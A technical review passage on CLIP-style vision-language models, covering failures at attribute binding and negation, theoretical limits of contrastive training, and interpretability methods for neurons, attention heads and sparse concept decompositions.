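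Thrush and colleagues tested CLIP and eleven other types of model, and none did much better than chance, while humans scored high. Not all of these failures come from binding. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), an earlier analysis found that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text.

The ARO benchmark (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) pairs each image with a correct caption and altered versions of that caption. One part swaps the attributes of two objects, and another swaps the two sides of a relation, so that "the horse eats the grass" becomes "the grass eats the horse". In tests by Koishigarina et al. (2025), CLIP scored 63% on both parts, compared with 50% for guessing. ARO also includes captions with shuffled words, but these are often ungrammatical, so a model can reject them without using the image.

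SugarCrepe, also from 2023, addresses this flaw by using fluent false captions, which it creates by replacing a word, adding one, or swapping two. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, an August 2026 preprint by Lo, reports 66,598 decisions by 14 CLIP-style models, including a SigLIP 2 model, on the replacement and swap questions. The table also shows the average distance between the embeddings of the true and false captions.

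| What the false caption changes | Mean distance between captions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps two objects | 0.266 | 64.9 |
| Swaps two attributes | 0.305 | 68.4 |
| Replaces a relation | 0.339 | 70.1 |
| Replaces an attribute | 0.410 | 82.8 |
| Replaces an object | 0.490 | 92.9 |

The distance caps the margin because the inner product of a unit-length image embedding with $t_{\text{true}}-t_{\text{swapped}}$ can't exceed the length of that difference. If the two captions lie close together, no image encoder can give them very different scores. A large distance makes a correct answer possible but doesn't guarantee it. Across the five kinds of question, accuracy and distance had a correlation of 0.99, though that is only five data points. When Lo ranked the individual questions by distance, accuracy rose from 58% in the lowest tenth to 93% in the highest.

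### Negation

Negation is a separate problem, because "a dog" and "no dog" contain different words and even a bag-of-words model could in principle tell them apart. But to score "no dog" correctly, the model has to reverse the usual effect of the word "dog". If two pictures differ only in whether a dog is present, and their embeddings are $x_{\text{with}}$ and $x_{\text{without}}$, then the embedding of "a dog" should have a positive inner product with $x_{\text{with}}-x_{\text{without}}$, and the embedding of "no dog" should have a negative one.

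In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested negation with about 79,000 examples from photos, videos and chest X-rays. For each picture, they listed objects that were present and absent objects that often appear in similar scenes. A language model then rephrased template captions to sound natural. In one task, the model being tested finds an image that matches a caption such as "a beach with no people". In the other, it picks the true description of an image from four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

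CLIP scored 39% on the four-option task with COCO photos, the highest of the five CLIP models of the same size compared. An appendix table lists a total of 16% for the same model on COCO, with no explanation for the difference. Larger encoders and SigLIP did no better than the basic CLIP models.

On another photo collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true option stated what the image contained, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was missing. A model that ignores "not" would produce this pattern. For a photo of a dog without a cat, such a model would score the false option "this image does not include a dog" above the true option "this image does not include a cat", because only the dog is in the photo.

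The text embeddings are consistent with this. CLIP's embeddings of captions such as "this image includes a cat" and "this image does not include a cat" overlapped when projected onto their main directions of variation. ConCLIP, an earlier model trained on negated captions, separated negated captions from ordinary ones but placed nearly all the negated ones at the same point, whatever object they mentioned.

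Alhamoud and colleagues attribute CLIP's failure to its training captions, which rarely mention what a picture lacks. They fine-tuned CLIP on CC12M with tens of millions of generated captions that mention absent objects. The table gives COCO scores as percentages, with recall measured over the first five results.

| Fine-tuning data | Recall, ordinary captions | Recall, negated captions | Four-option task |
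|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CC12M with its original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| CC12M with negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| The same, plus four-option questions | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Further training on ordinary captions raised recall in searches with negated captions by 6.5 points, and adding negated captions to the training raised it by another 3.3. The negated captions helped more on the four-option task. Training on four-option questions helped that task most, but it made both kinds of search worse, and the model still got almost half the questions wrong. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) also describes negation as unresolved despite this kind of training.

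A chat model can handle negation better than the CLIP encoder inside it. LLaVA did much better than CLIP on the four-option task, probably because a language model trained on ordinary text processes the options. But when *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 chat models on 7,379 two-choice questions, their accuracy still dropped substantially when the questions were negated.

### Binding information within each embedding

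The near-chance scores on swapped captions could mean that CLIP's encoders discard binding, or that the image and text encoders record it in ways that don't match. Koishigarina and colleagues tested which explanation holds using linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the frozen embeddings. For each object, such as a cube, they trained one probe to predict its colour from the image embedding and another to predict it from the text embedding. They then tested the probes on combinations of colour and object absent from the probes' training data.

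With eight colours and two objects per scene, the probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for texts, compared with about 12% for guessing. As the number of objects increased, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% for images but stayed above 80% for texts.

However, a probe can score well without much binding information. The researchers trained encoders to record which colours were present without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. The difference between 96% and 66% is therefore better evidence of binding information than the 96% alone, and the evidence is stronger for images than for texts.

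They also ran a visual search test that doesn't depend on reading colours one object at a time. Each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. Both colours and both shapes appeared in every picture, so the red sphere could be identified only by its combination of colour and shape. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected it more than 80% of the time in pictures with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own comparison of images with captions performed at chance.

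The researchers connected the two encoders by multiplying every text embedding by a matrix $A$ and using $x\cdot Ay$ as the score. They left CLIP's weights unchanged and trained only $A$, using contrastive training with swapped captions among the wrong answers. Unlike the constant shifts used to close the modality gap, a matrix can rotate and stretch the text embeddings. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the coloured shapes and from 50% to 94% on the animals.

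The correction also brought the probes' weights closer together, raising the cosine between the directions that encoded binding in images and in texts from 0.20 to 0.75 on the coloured shapes. The matrix helped less on real photos, where it raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 62% to 74%.

### What contrastive training rewards

Lo asks whether any pair of encoders could bind correctly and, if so, why training doesn't produce one. Kang and colleagues had earlier argued on theoretical grounds that no pair could. As Tran and Rossetto summarise the argument, a single shared space can faithfully represent at most one of basic descriptions, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation.

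Lo restates the requirements for scenes made of objects with attributes and shows that they can be met. If each scene's caption has a unique vector and the scene's image has the same vector, the true caption scores 1 and every other caption scores less. The image must also score higher with the name of each object it contains than with the name of any absent object. Vectors that meet both requirements exist if the number of objects in a scene is at most half the number of embedding dimensions, or 256 for a 512-dimensional CLIP model. Any impossibility result for this problem therefore needs an extra assumption. The proof doesn't cover negation or spatial relations, so it leaves those parts of Kang and colleagues' claim open.

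To measure how much training rewards binding, Lo uses a simplified contrastive loss in which each image comes with its true caption and one wrong caption. If the true caption scores higher by $m$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the wrong caption is a deliberate swap, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ the probability that a randomly drawn caption names the same objects and attributes.

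For any model that binds, we can make a "blind" copy by averaging its scores over all captions that name the same things. The copy gives the true caption and its swap the same score, so $m=0$ and its loss on such a pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. The original model's loss can't be below zero, so binding lowers the loss by at most $\log 2$ per pair.

On all other pairs, the wrong caption names different things. Suppose the original model scores the true caption at least $\Delta$ higher on these, and its scores for captions that name the same things differ by at most $R$. Averaging can move each of the two scores by at most $R$, so the copy still leads by at least $\Delta-2R$ and its loss is at most $e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$. Together, the two cases limit the extra reward for binding:

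$$L(\text{blind})-L(\text{binding})\le(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$$

If $\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}}=0.001$, the first term is $0.001\times0.693$, or about 0.0007. With $\Delta-2R=10$, the exponential term adds only about 0.00005. Guessing on every pair would give a loss of 0.693. Binding is still the best solution for a model with unlimited capacity, but limited capacity or stopping training early could easily outweigh such a small reduction in loss.

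The value of 0.0007 is not an estimate for CLIP itself, because the theorem assumes one wrong caption per image, while OpenAI's training used 32,767. At a rate of 0.001 per caption, about 33 of the wrong captions for each image would name the same things, which is surely far too many for a random web sample. Lo leaves open the case with many wrong captions and the question of which solution training selects when the reward is this small.

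### Two limits on the text side

People who search with CLIP usually want different wordings of a description to return similar results. This limits how far apart a caption and its swap can be. Consider a neutral caption that lists the same things without pairing them, such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". If the true and swapped captions both have a cosine of at least $1-\delta$ with it, each lies within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of it. The distance between them is then at most twice that, so

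$$M\le\lVert t_{\text{true}}-t_{\text{swapped}}\rVert\le2\sqrt{2\delta}$$

Lo measured how close 18 released text encoders come to this limit, using 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. In CLIP's ViT-L/14 model, swapped captions were 0.293 apart on average, which is 26% of the limit of 1.131. SigLIP 2's base model reached 32%, and all 18 encoders fell between 25% and 35%. These models could separate swapped captions about three times as far without placing either caption further from the neutral one. The measurement covers only text and colours, with one template for the neutral caption, so it doesn't directly test relations such as who is holding what.

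Lo's other limit concerns nested descriptions, such as "a man holding a cup with a red lid". It applies to encoders that repeatedly combine the vectors of a phrase's parts into one vector of length one. With $b$ parts at each level and $D$ levels, swapping two of the innermost parts leaves a margin of $2b^{-D}$ in the ideal case. For two parts per level and 512 dimensions, the margin falls below the background noise after about four levels, or two with a stricter threshold. The finite-dimensional version of the theorem depends on one estimate that Lo states but does not prove. The theorem doesn't cover every encoder, and a trained transformer may not combine phrases this way.

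Lo's results fit Koishigarina and colleagues' findings. If training barely rewards binding across images and texts, the two encoders can each record it without recording it in the same way. The matrix worked after training that included swapped captions, which raises $\pi$. Koishigarina and colleagues emphasize that the encoders already record the necessary information, while Lo also blames the way learned encoders combine objects and attributes. The matrix's modest gains on real photos are consistent with both explanations.

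### Training with swapped captions

NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced along with ARO, is the best-known attempt to fix binding. They fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights on COCO, with altered captions as extra wrong answers. Koishigarina and colleagues compared NegCLIP with their own matrix, using CLIP models of the same size. The figures are percentages.

| Model | ARO, attributes | ARO, relations | SugarCrepe, swaps | COCO, right result ranked first |
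|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63 | 63 | 62 | 30 |
| NegCLIP | 71 | 81 | 75 | 41 |
| CLIP with matrix trained on COCO | 69 | 82 | 74 | 41 |
| CLIP with matrix trained on other web images | 68 | 78 | 68 | 34 |

NegCLIP improves binding, but it still gets one in four swapped captions wrong. The comparison with the matrix suggests most of its gain doesn't require changing the encoders. Some of the gain also comes from training on COCO, since SugarCrepe uses COCO images and the matrix did worse on SugarCrepe's swaps when trained on other data. In a companion study that Lo cites, raising the share of deliberate swaps from none to all increased swap accuracy only from 62% to 70%, without affecting ordinary retrieval.

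Lo found that NegCLIP also moves swapped captions further apart, from 0.237 in the original model to 0.320. The cause is uncertain, because NegCLIP differs from the other fine-tuned models in how many weights were changed, the training data and the false captions used in training.

These gains don't extend to negation. NegCLIP scored 28.6% on Alhamoud and colleagues' four-option task with COCO photos, compared with 39.2% for CLIP. On synthetic images that differed by one object, negated captions reduced NegCLIP's recall by 23 points, the largest drop among the five models. Changing the encoder's weights also means that anyone with stored image embeddings must recompute them. The matrix avoids this, but it slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary single-object classification.

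### Rules about absence and roles

If an operator approves images that score high against "no weapon present", the word "weapon" could raise the score of the images the rule should reject, because the "no" has little effect in CLIP. It is safer to score "a photo of a weapon" and have the program reject images above a threshold, so that the negation happens in ordinary code rather than in the embedding. A low score still doesn't prove that there is no weapon. The wording also needs to stay fixed once the operator has chosen a threshold. Tran and Rossetto found that even adding a full stop to a query could change which images it returned.

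"The adult, not the child, holds the knife" is harder because it combines negation with binding. Swapping "adult" and "child" reverses the meaning but keeps the same words, so if one version passes a similarity threshold, the other probably will too. Splitting the rule into "an adult holding a knife" and "a child holding a knife" removes the negation, but a photo with an adult, a child and a knife may score high on both.

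A classifier trained on labelled photos of both situations might do better, since image embeddings contain more binding information than the similarity score reflects. But Koishigarina and colleagues' probes identified attributes in rendered scenes, so the operator would have to check that the classifier can identify who holds a knife in a real photo. A chat model could answer the question directly, but the operator should test it on pairs of photos with the roles reversed, asking the question in both plain and negated forms.

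## What do single neurons and attention heads in CLIP represent?

Some neurons and attention heads in CLIP respond mainly to one recognisable subject or property, such as Spider-Man or the seasons. Many others respond to several unrelated things or have no role that anyone has identified.

### Multimodal neurons

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied an early CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. To find out what makes a neuron fire, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to maximise the neuron's activation. They also searched a large image collection for the pictures that activate the neuron most.

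One neuron found through the image search responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. The researchers called such neurons multimodal, after human neurons that respond to one person's photograph, portrait and written name. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, most neurons in this model were easy to interpret. Some responded to world regions, emotions, famous people or art styles, and a few linked groups of people to harmful stereotypes.

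The images that activate a neuron most strongly don't always show everything it does. Goh and colleagues found neurons that behaved differently at medium and strong activations, so for a few neurons they labelled more than 1,500 images by hand and plotted how activation related to the subject of the image.

They also looked for a "San Francisco" neuron and found none, although the model could often identify their own photos as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. The city didn't seem to break down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the model stores it as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated way. An auditor who checks every neuron and finds none for a sensitive attribute therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't use that attribute.

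### Splitting a similarity score into parts

In a vision transformer, researchers can trace how much each attention head contributes to a similarity score. Each layer's attention contribution to the image embedding is a sum over heads and image positions:

$$a^l=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at position $i$ before layer $l$, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives this position when it updates the class token, and $W^{l,h}$ is the head's value-output matrix, which determines what information the head copies. Write $c^{l,h}$ for the head's total contribution after the final map $P$ into the shared space. Because the whole embedding is a sum, its unscaled score with any text $t$ also splits into parts:

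$$x\cdot t = Pz^0\cdot t+\sum_{l,h}c^{l,h}\cdot t+\sum_l Pm^l\cdot t$$

Dividing every term by the length of $x$ gives the cosine.

Suppose CLIP classifies a photo of a duck in a forest as either "waterbird" or "landbird". We can subtract the "landbird" score from the "waterbird" score and split the difference by attention head. In this invented example, a head that responds to shapes contributes 0.05, a head that responds to locations contributes −0.08, and everything else contributes 0.01. The total is −0.02, so CLIP picks "landbird". If we replace the location head's contribution with its average over many photos, say −0.01, the total becomes 0.05 and the answer changes to "waterbird".

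Gandelsman and colleagues used this replacement, called mean-ablation, to find out which layers matter in three OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP trained on public data. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs in ViT-L/14 lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing the direct contributions of every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, so they concentrated on the 64 heads in those four layers.

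Grouping the terms by image patch also gives a heat map of the regions that raise the score for a text. When Gandelsman and colleagues used these maps to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet pictures, they labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the next-best method. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise heat maps that only compare patch features with a text, because the final score may not use those features. Gandelsman and colleagues' maps avoid this problem because their terms sum to the embedding.

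### TextSpan

To describe a head in words, Gandelsman and colleagues look for sentences that account for how its output varies from image to image. For a set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$, they measure the variance that the sentences explain,

$$V(\mathcal{T})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k-\bar c)\big\rVert^2$$

where $c_k$ is the head's contribution for image $k$, $\bar c$ is its average over $K$ images, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part that lies in the space spanned by the sentences' embeddings. Finding the best set would take too long, so their algorithm, TextSpan, picks one sentence at a time:

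1. Record the head's contribution for every image.
2. Embed a pool of candidate sentences with the text encoder, and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
3. Compute the inner product of every sentence with every recorded contribution.
4. Choose the sentence whose inner products vary most across images.
5. Remove that sentence's direction from the contributions and from the remaining sentences.
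6. Repeat from step 3 until the list is long enough.

Step 5 stops the algorithm from choosing "a crimson colour" right after "a red colour", unless the second sentence explains something new.

The pool contained 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. The table gives a few of the top five sentences for six heads in ViT-L/14, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 23.

| Layer and head | Examples from the top five sentences | Apparent role |
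|---|---|---|
| 22, 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" | Shapes |
| 21, 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Places |
| 23, 10 | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" | Counting |
| 22, 7 | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves" | Seasons |
| 21, 7 | "A pin", "A thimble", "Picture taken in Rwanda" | Mostly small objects |
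| 20, 2 | "Image of a police car", "Picture taken in Laos", "Desert sandstorm" | None |

Many heads have lists like the last one. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack sentences that describe their role, or that some heads may make sense only in combination with others.

### Removing the location heads

Waterbirds is a test set that pastes photos of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds. CLIP tends to label the bird by its background. Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, marked the heads that seemed to represent locations, and mean-ablated their direct contributions. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result. The table shows percentage accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model did worst.

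| Heads ablated | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads, best of five tries | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

In ViT-L/14, accuracy on landbirds over water rose by 25 points and on waterbirds over land by 12, while accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by one point. This is what we would expect if the ablated heads carry information about the background. However, one random ablation gained 10 points, so a better score alone doesn't show that the labels were right. The gains were much smaller in the other two models, and their accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by 6 and 8 points.

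The edit removes only what these heads add directly to the embedding. Later layers still receive the heads' output, so some information about the background may remain.

### Second-order effects of neurons

The MLP layers contribute almost nothing directly, but their neurons still matter because later attention heads pick up their output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured this route. If neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i$ at position $i$ and adds the vector $p_iw_n$ there, its second-order effect on the image embedding is

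$$\phi_n=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i\big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\big(PW^{l',h}w_n\big)$$

The first bracket depends on the image, while the second depends only on the model's weights. For example, if the neuron has an activation of 2 at one patch and a later head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.3, this path adds 0.6 times a fixed vector.

Switching a neuron off and seeing what changes measures its indirect effect, but many neurons encode the same concept, so others make up for the missing one. Mean-ablating all the neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 52.3%. Removing only their second-order effects, with everything else held fixed, reduced it to 29.6%. The 29.6% figure shows how much information travels through second-order effects, but it overstates how badly the model would do without the layer, because the other neurons can't compensate.

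Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Its effect $\phi_n$ also stayed close to a single direction $r_n$ in the shared space and could be approximated as $\phi_n\approx k_nr_n+b_n$, where $k_n$ depends on the image and $b_n$ is a constant vector. Replacing the effect of every neuron in a layer with this approximation barely changed accuracy.

The researchers then wrote each direction as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings. One neuron's main words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". When the texts came from a pool of full sentences, the same neuron was matched with descriptions of a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a Bullmastiff's neck folds. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. The method needed 128 texts per neuron to bring accuracy close to the original, so the four or so words shown to a reader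 describe only part of what the neuron does.

The researchers tested the words by using them to fool the model. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they found the neurons that did most to separate the two and collected the words with the most weight in those neurons. A language model wrote captions that mentioned a dog and used these words, and an image generator made pictures from the captions. They then removed any picture that lacked a dog or contained a deer.

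The attack made CLIP label an average of 22.7 out of 100 generated dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 using words from random neurons and 3.3 using words chosen by their similarity to the class names. For four other pairs of classes, the attack worked on only 5 to 8 pictures out of 100, and for birds and frogs its lead over words chosen by similarity was within the variation between runs. Some of the attack's words name objects that push CLIP towards the wrong class, but the attack failed on most of the pictures.

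The formula covers only the information that attention heads copy. A neuron can also change where later heads attend, and the method leaves this out.

### Neuron–head pairs in ResNet CLIP

These methods don't work on the ResNet models in which Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons. A ResNet applies a non-linear function after each addition, so the final embedding is no longer a sum of what the layers added. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, therefore analyse only the end of the network, where an attention layer pools the last layer's neurons into one embedding. Apart from constant terms,

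$$x=\sum_n\sum_h\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i^h z_{i,n}\Big)w_{n,h}$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the value of neuron $n$ at position $i$ and $w_{n,h}$ is the row of head $h$'s matrix that belongs to that neuron.

For a given neuron and head, the part in brackets is a number, so the pair always moves the embedding along the same line. A neuron acts through 48 heads, each with its own direction, and the mix of these directions varies from image to image. Using one direction per pair kept ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, as the formula predicts. Accuracy fell to 66.9% with one direction per neuron and reached only 70.0% with four.

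Keeping the strongest 20% of neuron-head pairs and mean-ablating the rest lowered accuracy by only about 5%. A pair can also respond to a more specific concept than its neuron does. For example, one neuron responds most to butterflies, but its pair with head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. Many pairs are still polysemantic.

The text description of this pair missed the more specific concept, butterfly clothing. Its top words were "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies". The pool of candidate phrases doesn't fully explain the omission, because the pair's direction was much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing" when the researchers compared them directly. They found the connection to clothing by looking at the images.

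Bu and Gandelsman also compared pairs with labelled data. They picked the five pairs closest to "yellow" and tracked how much these pairs contributed to the embeddings of car photos from different years. The contribution had a correlation of 0.85 with the presence of yellow cars, and the same test for "convertible" gave 0.71.

### Reading concepts from the weights

TextSpan's description of a head depends on the images used to collect its outputs. If few of them show snow, for example, a head that responds to snow may look unimportant. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this by analysing the value-output matrix without running the model on any images. Their method, SITH, uses singular value decomposition, which splits what the matrix does to a vector $z$ into simple steps:

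$$Wz=\sum_{j=1}^{64}\sigma_j\,(u_j\cdot z)\,v_j$$

Each step measures how much of the input lies along $u_j$, multiplies this by the strength $\sigma_j$, and adds the result along the output direction $v_j$. ViT-L/14 has 64 of these output directions per head, or 4,096 across the last four layers.

The researchers map each $v_j$ into the shared space, correct for the modality gap, and describe it with concepts from ConceptNet, a large public database of words and phrases. Simply listing the nearest concepts can miss part of the meaning. A direction for "a red apple", for instance, might get only shades of red. The standard alternative adds whichever concept best matches the part still unexplained, but this tends to produce lists of unrelated words. Their algorithm, COMP, balances the two by choosing the concept $\gamma$ with the highest value of

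$$r\cdot\gamma+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\gamma\cdot s$$

where $r$ is the unexplained part of the direction, $S$ is the set of concepts already chosen, and $\lambda$ sets how much they should resemble each other. After each choice, it recalculates the weights of all the concepts, without allowing negative ones.

SITH described the strongest direction in layer 22, head 7 with the phrases "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter", "winter buds" and "winter in valley". TextSpan had found descriptions of seasons for the same head of the same model. In layer 20, head 4, TextSpan had found sentences about the number of people, and SITH found a direction for pairs, described by phrases including "two girls" and "comedy duos".

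This agreement is encouraging because SITH uses no images, but both methods depend on the same text encoder and could share its errors. The weights also show only what a head can add. How often it does so depends on the images and on where the head attends.

### Testing the labels

Every head gets a description, whether or not it has a describable role, because the algorithms always return the best matches from a fixed pool of candidate descriptions. The pool can also favour certain roles. After seeing their first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences of the kinds they had noticed, such as colours and letters. Heads with those roles were therefore more likely to get a coherent list than heads whose roles nobody had thought of.

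One way to test the descriptions is to rebuild the model from them. With 60 sentences for each of the 64 heads, and everything else mean-ablated, ViT-L/14 scored 72.8% on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% originally. This result is limited support for the descriptions, because each head in this model works with only 64 dimensions (1,024 divided among 16 heads), so any 60 independent directions would cover most of what it can add. The sentences also beat both common words and random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60, which is more informative.

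Other studies measure how coherent the descriptions are. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six CLIP models and had ChatGPT name the property that each head's sentences shared, with five hand-labelled heads as examples. The concepts were less entangled in the two largest models (scores of 0.34 and 0.36) than in the four smaller ones (0.44 to 0.54). *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) scores how well a head's sentences fit a single label. Gentile and colleagues asked a language model to rate the coherence of their concept lists. A high coherence score means that a list makes sense to a reader, but it doesn't show that the model uses the head in that way.

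The preprint *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that, unlike correlations, ablation can show that a component causes a behaviour, though it notes that the method has limitations. Gentile and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test with single directions. They had a language model pick out the directions whose concepts described backgrounds, then set the strengths of those directions to zero.

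| Edit to ViT-L/14 | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random directions removed, average of five runs | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole location heads removed, using TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions removed, using SITH | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Removing the same number of random directions made the model slightly worse, so the labels helped to find the right directions to remove. Targeting directions instead of whole heads added less than three points. The same approach had much smaller effects elsewhere. Strengthening the directions related to a task and weakening the others raised accuracy by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.8 on textures and 0.3 on aircraft, while random changes lowered it slightly.

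Similar evidence comes from models that generate text. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) suppressed or strengthened chosen concepts in the output of language and vision-language models by editing as few as 1% of their attention heads.

Better performance is still weak evidence that any particular label is correct. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated each of the 144 heads in a ViT-B model in turn and raised retrieval recall by up to 1.2% by removing a single head, without needing to know what it represented. The Waterbirds edits also remove components as a group, so one wrong label could go unnoticed. A stricter test would ablate one head labelled "colour" and check that the model gets worse at recognising colours but not shapes. It would also help to leave unclear heads unlabelled, as the November 2026 preprint *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression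 of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* does when it searches for heads that read text.

Even correct labels may not be enough to remove a concept. Gentile and colleagues suppressed the directions they had labelled as nudity, violence and similar content, then searched a mixed collection with unsafe queries to test whether the model returned their safe counterparts. The share of queries with the safe counterpart in the top ten results rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text and from 38.9% to 40.4% for images. The edit covered only attention heads, so the model may represent that content in other components, or in directions whose descriptions don't mention it.

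## Can a CLIP embedding be split into concepts with names?

Researchers can rewrite a CLIP embedding as a weighted sum of named concepts, such as "dog" and "beach", and keep much of the information about the picture. The sum is an approximation, and some of the names are misleading. One method, SpLiCE, starts from a fixed list of words and computes a weight for each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns directions from a large set of embeddings, and researchers name them afterwards.

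### SpLiCE and its fixed vocabulary

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) built the vocabulary for *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* from the captions of LAION-400M, a web dataset used to train many open CLIP models. They took the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, and dropped concepts whose embeddings were nearly identical. They also filtered out sexually explicit and similar captions, so an auditor looking for such content may have to add words to the list.

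Because of the modality gap, an image embedding can't be built directly from text embeddings with positive weights. SpLiCE therefore applies full centring first, with one mean for images and another for concepts. Write $\tilde x$ for the resulting image vector and $C$ for the matrix whose columns $c_j$ are the concept vectors. SpLiCE chooses the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-\tilde x\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j$$

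The first term measures how badly the sum fits the image's embedding. The second adds a penalty proportional to the total weight, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. With $\lambda$ around 0.2 to 0.3, their solutions used 5 to 20 concepts per image.

At the solution, every concept in use has an inner product of exactly $\lambda$ with the unexplained part of the image, $\tilde x-Cw$, and no other concept has a higher one. Take an invented photo of a dog on a beach, with $\lambda=0.25$. The image has cosines of 0.60 with "dog", 0.50 with "beach" and 0.50 with "puppy". Among the concepts, the cosines are 0.10 for dog and beach, 0.80 for dog and puppy, and 0.20 for beach and puppy. If only "dog" and "beach" are in use, their weights satisfy

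$$w_{\text{dog}}+0.10\,w_{\text{beach}}=0.60-0.25,\qquad 0.10\,w_{\text{dog}}+w_{\text{beach}}=0.50-0.25$$

which gives 0.33 for "dog" and 0.22 for "beach". What remains for "puppy" is 0.50 − 0.80 × 0.33 − 0.20 × 0.22, or about 0.19. That is below 0.25, so "puppy" gets a weight of zero, even though it matches the photo as well as "beach" does. A concept's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the picture.

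The method assumes that CLIP adds concepts together. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet pictures on one blank canvas and comparing the combined picture's embedding with a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. The best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, which gave a cosine similarity of 0.76. The assumption roughly holds, but a sum of single words can't record binding, meaning which attribute belongs to which object.

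The lists can still reveal patterns in a dataset. ImageNet's monarch butterfly class had a large weight on "lilac flowers", and a manual check found purple flowers in nearly half of the class's validation images.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its concepts

An SAE has an encoder that turns an embedding $x$ into a long list of activations $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the embedding from them:

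$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to reduce the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. With $K=2$, scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1 become 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned concept, and $z$ contains the concepts' weights.

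An older design uses a penalty on the sum of the activations, much like SpLiCE's, instead of TopK. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) explains that this penalty makes all activations too small. TopK avoids that, but it uses the same number of concepts for a plain wall and a crowded street. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated picture can use more concepts than a simple one.

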